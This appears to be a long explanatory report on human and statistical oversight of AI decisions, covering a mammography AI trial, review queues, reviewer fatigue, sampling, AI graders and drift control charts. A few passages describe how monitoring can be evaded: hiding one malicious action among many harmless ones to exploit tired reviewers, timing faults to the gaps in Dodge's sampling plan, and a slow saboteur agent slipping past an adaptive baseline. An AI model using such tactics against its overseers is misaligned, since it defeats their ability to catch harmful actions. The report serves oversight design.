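Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists first looked at the scan without the marks and then turned them on. If the program failed to score a scan, two radiologists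 read it as usual, which is a sensible default for any escalation system.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported this rate. The counts of readings and detected cancers come from an earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

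| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The trial was designed to show that this would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 per cent. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower with AI support, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the trial narrowly met this target. It did not establish a reduction, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12 per cent as one. There were 82 interval cancers in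 the AI group and 93 in the other group.

The sensitivity figures count interval cancers as missed. Sensitivity rose mainly because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group. The group also had 11 fewer interval cancers, but this contributed much less. The source of the increase matters because some cancers would never have caused illness, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without helping the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, where this concern is greatest. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

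The score was good at concentrating cancers in a small group of scans. In an interim analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the results by score:

| Score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | About 210 |
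| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | About 14 |

MASAI is strong evidence for using a score to allocate extra human attention, but it provides no direct evidence about letting a system clear low-risk cases alone, because at least one radiologist read every scan, including those with scores of 1 to 7. The table may also undercount cancers in these scans, because it includes only the cancers that screening found, and a radiologist who knows that a scan has a low score may look less carefully.

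The trial also cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the marks. Readers might have found more cancers in the AI group because two people read the riskiest scans, which also happened in the other group, or because the score and marks showed them where to look. The second explanation is more likely, since the AI group had fewer readings overall.

The radiologists, most of them experienced, were told to recall women whose scans the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, except for obvious false positives. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women for further tests.

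The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in one country. Studies elsewhere found broadly similar results but did not use random assignment. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and cut readers' workload by a third. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

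### Queues of referred cases

Reducing the number of readings does not guarantee that the remaining ones are finished sooner. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, and even a few referrals can cause long delays if they arrive faster than reviewers can handle them.

The retailer's rules refer 120 refund requests a day. If each takes a clerk four minutes, the work takes 480 minutes, exactly one eight-hour shift. One clerk is still not enough, because requests arrive at uneven intervals and a clerk who is idle in a quiet half-hour cannot work on requests that have not yet arrived.

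The simplest queue model has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average of *s*. Utilisation, *ρ*, is the average amount of work that arrives divided by the amount the reviewer can do. The average wait before a review starts is

*s* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

| Referrals per day | Utilisation | Average wait before a four-minute review |
|---|---|---|
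| 60 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 96 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 76 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | No limit: the backlog keeps growing |

These are long-run averages in working time, and they assume that unfinished requests carry over to the next day. Going from 96 to 108 referrals adds an eighth to the clerk's work but more than doubles the wait, so a small change in the agent's threshold can greatly affect how long customers wait.

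If two clerks share one queue of 120 referrals, the average wait falls to about 80 seconds. The wait is short because each clerk is free half the time. The retailer can fill that time with work the clerks can put aside when a referral arrives, such as checking a sample of refunds the agent has already paid.

*Queue & AI* (2026) uses a similar model for organisations where people review AI output. It adds rework, since errors that escape review may come back as new tasks. It also accounts for variation in review times. If every refund took exactly four minutes to check, the waits in the table would be half as long, while a few very long cases would make them longer. According to the paper, the shortage is often of senior reviewers or specialists, so spare capacity elsewhere in the team may not help.

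How much a delay in review matters depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which proposes a design for controlling agents in regulated work, compares the human response time with how long an action can still be undone. Suppose the agent pays a flagged refund immediately and the bank lets the retailer cancel within 30 minutes. With an average wait of 36 minutes, many reviews would come too late to recover the money. Holding the payment until the review would avoid this.

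*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assigns delay a cost that rises with the length of the queue. Adding that cost to the price of a review in the threshold formula would raise the threshold on busy days, so the agent would refer only the riskier requests. Waits would be shorter, but the retailer would accept a few more unchecked errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) instead proposes a fixed cap on total review time, such as 100 hours a week, and leaves any remaining cases in the queue. The cap removes the pressure to rush but doesn't help the people waiting, and the backlog still grows if more work arrives in an average week than the cap allows.

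### Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue

Without such a cap, reviewers may deal with a long queue by checking each case less carefully. The overload then causes missed errors as well as delay. Turan simulated this using the 125 coding-agent actions from the scoring test. In the simulation, a reviewer who reaches review number *n* catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

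*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before fatigue begins. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 90 per cent at the 30th and 50 per cent at the 50th. From the 65th review onwards, the rate stays at 20 per cent.

Turan then varied the score at which the system referred an action to the reviewer. Referring few actions lets many dangerous ones run without review, but referring many tires the reviewer, who then approves dangerous actions that a fresh reviewer would have stopped. The best referral rate balances these losses.

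| Reviewer capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, referring every action to a human reviewer with a capacity of 25 lets 57 per cent of the dangerous actions through, compared with 42 per cent at the best referral rate.

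Turan assumed the simulation's fatigue curve and did not measure it in people, and the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If the reviewer's catch rate stayed the same all day, referring every action would always stop the most dangerous ones, however much time the reviews took.

The percentages are even less likely to apply elsewhere. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, but it also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands from the start. The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous ones were spread evenly through the list, full referral to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would let about 52 per cent through instead of 57.

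The simulation does show a cost that the threshold formula omits. The formula holds the reviewer's catch rate fixed, so a needless referral costs only the review time. Suppose a clerk is already tiring at the rate Turan assumes and has 20 more $400 refund requests to review, 2 per cent of them bad. One needless referral before them lowers the clerk's catch rate on each by 2 percentage points. The average added loss is 20 × 0.02 × 0.02 × $400, or $3.20, which is more than the $2 cost of the needless review itself.

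An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a cautious system that referred 88 per cent of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one had about a 40 per cent chance of approval. A system that referred only 26 per cent of routine actions kept that chance at zero until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions, but by 250 it offered no more protection than the cautious system.

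The retailer could measure its clerks' fatigue instead of assuming a curve. It could give each clerk 60 referrals on some days and 100 on others, choosing the days at random, and plant known errors among the referrals. With 200 planted errors at each workload, a fall in the catch rate from 75 to 60 per cent would be easy to tell from chance. If the rate did not fall, the retailer could set its referral limit from the waiting times alone, at least up to 100 referrals per clerk per day.

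## Sampling: what reviewing some of the work shows about the rest

Under exception escalation, clerks do not see the 1,880 refund requests a day that meet no condition for referral. Reviewing some of these afterwards can support an estimate for all of them, but only if the reviewed requests were chosen at random.

### Random and convenient samples

Suppose clerks review 100 of a day's 2,000 refund decisions and find two bad ones. This alone shows only that the day's total is between 2 and 1,902, because the 1,900 unreviewed decisions could all be good or all be bad. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) derives limits of this kind and distinguishes them from a confidence interval, which depends on how the reviewers chose the cases. If they chose at random, the plausible range is narrower. If 400 of the 2,000 decisions were bad, a random 100 would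 contain about 20 bad ones, and finding only two would be extremely unlikely.

That reasoning fails when people review whatever is easiest to obtain, such as complaints. A customer who receives both a replacement kettle and a refund has no reason to complain, so a sample of complaints contains too many wrongful refusals and almost no wrongful payments. Reviewing ten times as many complaints would not correct this.

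Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, measured how far a selected sample can mislead. Their company used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to grade whether database queries matched the questions they were meant to answer. The team compared its grades with two people's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.04 on 234 cases drawn mainly from those the grader had flagged, and 0.42 on 200 random cases. The flagged cases helped the team find that the grader was rejecting queries for including legitimate but unusual category codes, but only the random cases show how well it ordinarily performs.

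Hand-picked cases can still show that a weakness exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test for auditors who choose each case based on the previous one. About 20 cases are sometimes enough for a firm conclusion about whether a weakness exists, but the same cases cannot be used to estimate average performance.

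The retailer can get a random sample by having a program draw from the full list of decisions after the agent has made them. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, lists three ways to do this: select each item with a fixed probability, take every *n*th item, or take one item at random from each block of *n*. Taking every *n*th item is the simplest method but the easiest to predict.

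Even a properly drawn sample can give a misleading error rate if some reviews take longer than others. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2019) warns that if bad items take longer to verify, leaving out unfinished reviews makes the error rate look too low. A clerk who suspects a faked photograph may wait days for the manufacturer's opinion, so the retailer should not calculate the rate until nearly all the reviews are finished.

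### The chance of finding an error

If a share *p* of decisions is bad, a randomly chosen decision is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* decisions in a sample are acceptable is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of drawing at least one bad decision is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At an error rate of 2 per cent, a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance of containing an error. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent.

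*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses this formula to plan a different kind of check. It proposes that auditors question researchers at AI companies to find out whether anyone understands the AI-written work they are responsible for. The first three rows below are the paper's figures for the number of audits needed, and the last three apply the formula to lower rates.

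| Failure rate | For a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Seventeen audits a quarter are therefore enough to reveal a widespread problem, but far too few to reveal a rare one. For lower failure rates, Bodkin and colleagues suggest also choosing work to audit by signs of risk. Seventeen audits are also too few to measure the failure rate precisely. If four fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 47 per cent.

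The formula assumes the cases are independent, which may not be true if the reviewer samples them in groups. A hundred refunds from one warehouse may share a fault in its shipping log. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent wrongly declared some systems better than others in 18.8 per cent of runs. Allowing for the grouping by project reduced this error rate to 3.5 per cent.

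### The rule of three

A sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but does not show that the rate is zero. The 95 per cent limit is the error rate *p* at which the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is 5 per cent. For small *p*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. If clerks find no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions, the retailer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, because at a true rate of 1 per cent or more, a sample of that size would be free of errors at most 5 per cent of the time.

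One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two raise it to about 2.1 per cent. By the same rule, even if the agent had correctly handled all 200 large requests that the retailer required in its shadow run, its error rate on large refunds could still have been as high as 1.5 per cent.

All these limits assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If clerks miss 25 per cent of errors, 300 apparently clean decisions count as only 225, and the limit rises from 1 to about 1.3 per cent. If reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the limit rises to about 7 per cent.

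The retailer also has to choose the sample size before looking at the results. Someone who checks the interval after each case and stops when it looks good will too often stop after a run of lucky results. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 reviews of 3,000 cases each and recalculated an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5 per cent of reviews. A confidence sequence, a wider interval designed for continual checking, did so in 99.5 per cent.

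### Number and percentage

The precision of an estimated error rate depends almost entirely on the number of cases reviewed, but sampling policies often specify a percentage instead, such as 5 per cent of all cases.

| Decisions in the period | Highest plausible error rate after 300 clean reviews | Size of a 5% sample | Highest plausible error rate if the 5% sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | 100 | 2.9% |
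| 20,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,000,000 | 1.0% | 100,000 | 0.003% |

Reviewing 300 decisions gives almost as precise an estimate for a total of two million as for a total of 2,000. The small difference comes from the finite-population factor, 1 − *n*/*N*, by which statisticians multiply the variance of an estimate when they draw *n* items from a total of *N*. The factor is 0.85 for 300 items from 2,000, which makes the margin of error 8 per cent narrower, but it has no visible effect for 300 items from two million.

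A fixed percentage therefore gives a small operation too few reviews and a large one more than it needs. A shop with 50 refunds a day would check two or three a day under a 5 per cent rule, and would need about four months to reach 300 reviews. It would do better to check every refund for six days.

The percentage does determine how many errors could remain in total. At every volume in the table, just under 60 bad decisions could remain after a clean 5 per cent sample. If the retailer cannot tolerate 60 bad decisions of some kind, it has to check a larger share of all decisions of that kind, however many it has already checked.

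### Stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection, so small groups of decisions may barely appear. Stratified sampling divides the decisions into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each.

Suppose 1,700 of the day's refund decisions involve less than $100 and 300 involve more. Clerks check 100 from each group and find one error among the small refunds and six among the large ones. The error rate in the combined sample is 3.5 per cent, but large refunds make up half the sample and only 15 per cent of the day's decisions. To estimate the day's overall error rate, the retailer has to weight each group's rate by its share of all decisions: 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 6% = 1.75%.

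How the reviews are divided among the strata affects precision. Choi and colleagues grouped a model's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. When they drew equal numbers from each stratum, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.56 percentage points. When they drew in proportion to each stratum's size, the error was 2.46 points. A simple random sample of 200 would have been off by about 2.8 points, so equal division was considerably worse than not using strata at all. Most of the answers were in one large stratum, but equal division put most of the reviews in the others.

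A third division, Neyman allocation, also draws more from strata where the results vary most. It did only slightly better, at 2.41 points, even though it used the true variation, which a real auditor would not know. None of the three requires the model's confidence to be calibrated, because the confidence is used only to sort the answers into groups. Drawing equal numbers from each stratum does make sense if the retailer also wants to know the error rate for large refunds.

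### Risk-weighted samples

When errors are rare, most reviews find nothing. A risk-weighted sample gives suspicious cases a higher chance of selection, which by itself would exaggerate the error rate. Weighting each case by one divided by its selection probability removes this bias.

In the earlier example, the 200 highest-scoring requests contained 24 of the day's 40 bad decisions. Suppose the retailer reviews each of those 200 with probability 1/2 and each of the other 1,800 with probability 1/8. On average, clerks review 325 decisions and find 14 errors, 12 in the high-scoring group and 2 in the rest. The error rate among reviewed decisions is 4.3 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 2 per cent. Counting each error from the first group as 2 and each from the second as 8 gives the correct total, 12 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 40.

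The weights work because an error with a 1/8 chance of selection appears in one sample in eight on average and counts as 8 when it does, so its average contribution is 1. The same holds for any known probability greater than zero. If low-scoring requests had no chance of selection, no weight could make the estimate include the 16 errors among them.

A simple random sample of 325 decisions would find only six or seven bad ones. Weighting the sample by risk doubles that number, but it reduces the typical error in the estimated total only from about 14 bad decisions to about 12. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where finding one more or one fewer bad decision changes the estimated total by 8.

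Pinterest has used this method daily for more than a year to estimate what share of users' views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects each item according to its number of views and a risk score from another model. Adding the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as selecting by views alone, depending on the policy.

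In simulations, moderate use of the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 per cent. Relying on it more heavily, by raising the score to the fourth power, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as under moderate use, because a few low-scoring violations then carried very large weights. When the score became less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63 per cent but the estimate stayed unbiased. An outdated risk score therefore makes the retailer's estimate of its error rate less precise but does not bias it.

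### Acceptance sampling

The same problem arose in manufacturing long before it arose in software. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) shows how a buyer can decide whether to accept a batch of goods by inspecting only part of it, at the lowest cost for a given protection against bad batches.

In the simplest plan, an inspector checks *n* items and accepts the batch if no more than *c* are defective. The designer chooses *n* and *c* to limit the risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one. According to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*, designers commonly choose values that reject only 5 per cent of batches with a defect rate the buyer considers acceptable, and accept only 10 per cent of batches with a rate the buyer considers intolerable.

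The retailer could use such a plan if it held each day's refunds until evening. Suppose it considers an error rate of 1 per cent acceptable and 5 per cent intolerable. Clerks check 132 refunds and release the rest if they find three or fewer errors. Otherwise they check the whole batch. They would release about 96 per cent of batches without a full check if the error rate were 1 per cent, and about 10 per cent if it were 5 per cent. At the agent's usual rate of 2 per cent, they would release about 73 per cent this way and have to check the whole batch roughly every fourth day.

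Acceptance sampling is a way to decide what to do with a batch. Control charts compare samples over time to help detect whether the process that produces the batches has changed.

### Dodge's continuous plan

Many kinds of work arrive in a stream with no natural batches. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for this case, which Hryniewicz sets out in two steps:

1. Check every item until *i* in a row are good.
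2. Then check only a fraction *f*, chosen at random. At the first defect, return to step 1.

For the refund agent, step 1 is prepare-for-approval and step 2 is light sampling, so the plan moves the agent between the two patterns according to its recent record. In the long run, the share of items checked is

*F* = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)^*i*).

The table shows the results for *i* = 50 and *f* = 0.1, assuming that clerks also check the sampled refunds before payment and correct every error they find.

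| Agent's error rate | Average length of a spell of full checking | Average length of a spell of sampling | Share of refunds checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 refunds | 10,000 refunds | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 65 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 200 | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.4% |

Checking increases automatically as the error rate rises. The error rate left after checking peaks at about 2.2 per cent, when the agent's own error rate is about 4 per cent. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

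The limit depends on how many errors reviewers catch. If clerks miss 25 per cent of the errors in the work they check, they correct fewer errors and return to full checking less often. Compared with clerks who miss none, at an error rate of 5 per cent, the share of work checked falls from 59 to 43 per cent and the final error rate rises from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent.

Dodge also assumed a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but a different one, which is 15 per cent with these settings. The worst case is a process that produces 50 good items, which ends the full checking, and then only bad ones until a clerk samples one. That takes ten items on average, so nine bad ones get through in every 60. Ordinary faults do not follow this pattern, but a fraudster who could tell when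 full checking had stopped might.

The bigger problem for staffing is how often the plan switches. With 2,000 refunds a day and an error rate of 1 per cent, clerks would return to full checking about twice a day if a single error triggered the switch. Dodge and a colleague, Mary Torrey, addressed this in 1951 with a version that returns to full checking only if a second defect turns up soon after the first. Later plans have several levels of sampling and reduce checking as the good record grows longer.

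### AI graders corrected by people

A language model can grade every decision for much less than a clerk would cost, but it also makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference combines the model's grades with a random sample that people have also reviewed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts with the percentage of all decisions that the model marked wrong. It then subtracts the difference between the percentage of the sample that the model marked wrong and the percentage that the human reviewers did.

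Suppose the grader flags 2 per cent of a month's 60,000 refund decisions as errors. Clerks review a random 400 of the 60,000 and find 12 errors (3 per cent), while the grader flagged 8 (2 per cent). The grader's rate on the sample is 1 percentage point too low, so the corrected estimate for the month is 2 + 1 = 3 per cent.

In this example the clerks' sample alone would also have given 3 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points either way. The grader can narrow that margin, by an amount that depends on whether it flagged the same cases as the clerks. If all 8 of the grader's flags are among the 12 errors, the margin falls to about 1 point, as if the clerks had reviewed nearly three times as many cases. If only 4 of the 8 are real errors, the margin stays at about 1.7 points.

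Another correction uses the grader's measured error rates. If the grader catches a share *r* of errors and has a false-alarm rate *f* (no longer Dodge's sampling fraction), the true error rate is

(flagged rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true violation rate is 0.1 per cent, and a grader that catches 90 per cent of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces a measured rate 90 per cent too high. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms. It also has people check a random part of each day's sample.

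This second correction often saves no human work. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's exam answers, which made 56 pairings. Measuring the grader's error rates would have taken fewer human reviews than estimating the graded model's accuracy directly in only 6 of these pairings, and in none on a second exam with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, 84 per cent of its grades were right, but the method would have needed about four times as many human reviews as a direct sample. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a grader could get most grades right without being good at spotting the wrong answers.

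A grader's error rates may also differ between agents. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three graders recognised 84 to 88 per cent of successes when an agent's work was short, but only 18 to 48 per cent when it was long. In their own partly simulated test of four agents, a correction based on one set of error rates was off by as much as 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four correctly in 250 attempts. Random human reviews of each agent's work kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points, even though the grader was just as unreliable.

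The grader's instructions can also affect its results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that small changes in wording or the choice of model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The retailer therefore needs a new human-reviewed sample whenever it changes the refund agent, the grader or the grader's instructions.

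Besides correcting the results of their text-to-SQL grader, GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues replaced it with an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, which reached a kappa of 0.94 on the same 200 random cases. For high-stakes work, they use three strong graders and send a case to a person when the three disagree. The graders disagreed on about 10 per cent of the harder set of 234 cases.

### Reviewer error and disagreement

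All these methods treat the human verdict as correct, but reviewers make mistakes and disagree about what counts as an error. In *RAGAL* (2026), a report on a support assistant at a government agency, people rechecked the first 21 verdicts of an AI grader and judged about 76 per cent of them sound. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 55 to 89 per cent.

The standard reviewers apply can affect a sample's results far more than chance does. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 clinical notes written by three commercial AI scribes from the same 142 consultations. An AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of models that included the same one then decided which to uphold. One reviewing model upheld 9.3 per cent of a sample of the proposed errors when told to reject any doubtful finding, and 79.0 per cent when given a lenient instruction.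 The share of sampled notes found to contain an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent, depending on the standard.

Clinicians checked random samples of the findings that met the strict standard and agreed with 32 of 33. But one clinician looked at nine important findings that the models had rejected and considered all nine genuine failures. The strict count is therefore too low, although the errors it does include are reliable. Before the first review, the retailer needs a written definition of a bad refund decision that covers cases such as a correct payment with the wrong reason recorded.

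People are also less able to correct an AI grader when they disagree with each other. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that a correction held up when human raters gave stable scores, but not on measures where the result depended on who did the rating. The safety measures were among those on which AI graders differed most from people, so the paper recommends human validation for them.

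Even with an agreed definition, clerks' ordinary mistakes can make a low error rate look much higher. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, clerks with a miss rate of 25 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would flag about 19 decisions in a random sample of 300, an apparent error rate of 6.4 per cent. The correction for graders works here too, since (6.4 − 5) / (75 − 5) gives 2 per cent. But it relies on an accurate false-alarm rate. If that rate were actually 6 per cent, the same apparent error rate would correct to about 0.6 per cent.

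Having a senior clerk review all 19 flagged decisions again is safer, takes little time and removes most of the false alarms. The errors that the first clerk missed are harder to find, because the other 281 decisions contain only one or two of them. Planting known errors among the decisions makes it possible to measure how often the clerk misses an error with far fewer reviews.

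## Detecting drift from repeated samples

A random sample gives the agent's error rate for one period. To learn whether the rate is changing, the retailer has to compare samples from different days and decide which differences are too large to be due to chance. A change over time in a system's error rate or behaviour is called drift.

### Sources of drift and fixed test cases

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the incoming prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as possible sources of drift. The retailer mainly needs to distinguish changes in the model, its instructions or tools, the incoming work and the reviewers. The incoming work changes if, say, a new supplier packs kettles badly. If a new reviewing clerk reads the returns policy more strictly, the measured error rate rises even though the agent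 behaves as before.

The retailer may not know that its model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that providers update hosted models without changing the address customers' software uses to reach them. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendations, makes the same point about models used as graders. The system stores the grader's identity and scores after every run and compares the scores with earlier ones.

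Re-running a fixed set of test cases shows whether the agent itself has changed. Suppose the retailer keeps 500 past requests with agreed correct decisions and runs the agent on them every night with payments blocked. The requests stay the same, so any change in the results beyond random variation must come from the model, its instructions or its tools. The test must use a copy of each customer's records from the original date, because live records would show refunds already paid, and the agent would rightly refuse to pay them again.

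To check the reviewers, the retailer can add decisions that were already reviewed, unmarked, to the clerks' daily sample. The decisions haven't changed, so a run of different verdicts means that the clerks are applying a different standard.

| What has changed | Errors on the fixed test cases | Errors in the daily sample | Verdicts on old decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or tools | Change | Change | Stay the same |
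| Incoming work | Stay the same | Change | Stay the same |
| Reviewers | Stay the same | Appear to change | Change |

Fixed cases also have a statistical advantage, because each case can be compared with its own earlier result. If 11 of the 500 have gone from right to wrong overnight and one from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Running the agent again with last week's instructions would help show whether the instructions or the model caused the change.

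An overall score on the test cases can hide a serious fault in one kind of work. Chishti and colleagues propose grouping the cases by risk and giving each group its own pass mark, such as 95 per cent for database code and 100 per cent for correctly formatted output. They tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and authentication tasks stayed mostly stable across models, while tasks with structured output often broke. One database function passed its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one the next day, which the team took as a possible sign of an unannounced update. This is weak evidence, because results from the same prompts also varied between runs.

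*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applied re-reviewing old items to AI graders. The grader re-scored a fixed set of 200 human-labelled answers, one for every five new items in the stream. When Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified a changed grader in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 items.

The rechecks have to be frequent. In tests with only 50 labelled answers and one recheck for every 20 items, the grader was made artificially harsher, and the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs because the main alarm went off before enough rechecks had accumulated. A retailer that re-reviews two or three old refunds a day could likewise blame its clerks when its reviewers have become stricter.

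### A control chart for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has given the agent access to the shipping log, and its error rate has settled at 1 per cent. Every day clerks review 100 randomly chosen decisions. A control chart plots the daily number of errors against a limit that chance would rarely exceed. In the classic version, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, the limit lies three standard deviations (three sigma) above the usual rate:

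*p* + 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* at 0.01 and *n* at 100, the limit is 3.98 per cent, so the chart signals on any day with four or more errors.

If the true rate stays at 1 per cent, the chance of four or more errors in a day is 1.8 per cent, and a false signal comes about every 54 days. If the rate rises to 3 per cent, the daily chance of a signal is about 35 per cent, and detection takes 2.8 days on average. In that time the agent makes about 170 wrong decisions, roughly 113 more than at its old rate. If each extra error were a wrong payment of $60, the extra errors would cost the retailer about $6,800.

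Changing the limit exchanges false signals for delay.

| Errors in a day that trigger a signal | Average time between false signals | Average time to detect a rise to 2% | Average time to detect a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 days | 3.1 days | 1.7 days |
| 4 | 54 days | 7.1 days | 2.8 days |
| 5 | 291 days | 20 days | 5.5 days |

These figures assume that clerks recognise every error. If they miss 25 per cent of errors, the recorded error rate rises from 0.75 to 2.25 per cent instead of from 1 to 3 per cent. The limit is still four errors, but detection takes 5.3 days, and the agent makes about 320 wrong decisions in the meantime.

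The retailer also has to estimate the usual error rate, and a month of samples gives only a rough estimate. Thirty errors in 3,000 reviews are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. If the true rate is 1.4 per cent, false signals come every 19 days instead of every 54.

A chart of the overall rate can miss drift in a small part of the work. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell in a single topic, in a way that the cheap grader could not detect. When the drop was mild, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even with a stronger grader checking 30 per cent of the items, but separate monitors for each topic did with the same amount of checking. The retailer could keep one chart for refunds and another for warranty claims, though each extra chart would add false signals.

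A fixed baseline cannot distinguish a fault from a legitimate change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations of agents that learn from one another. A fixed baseline flagged ordinary learning, while a baseline updated with recent data missed a saboteur that acted slowly enough.

### CUSUM and EWMA

A Shewhart chart judges each day by itself. Five days with three errors each would be strong evidence of a problem, yet none of them reaches a limit of four. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence over from one day to the next:

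*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*).

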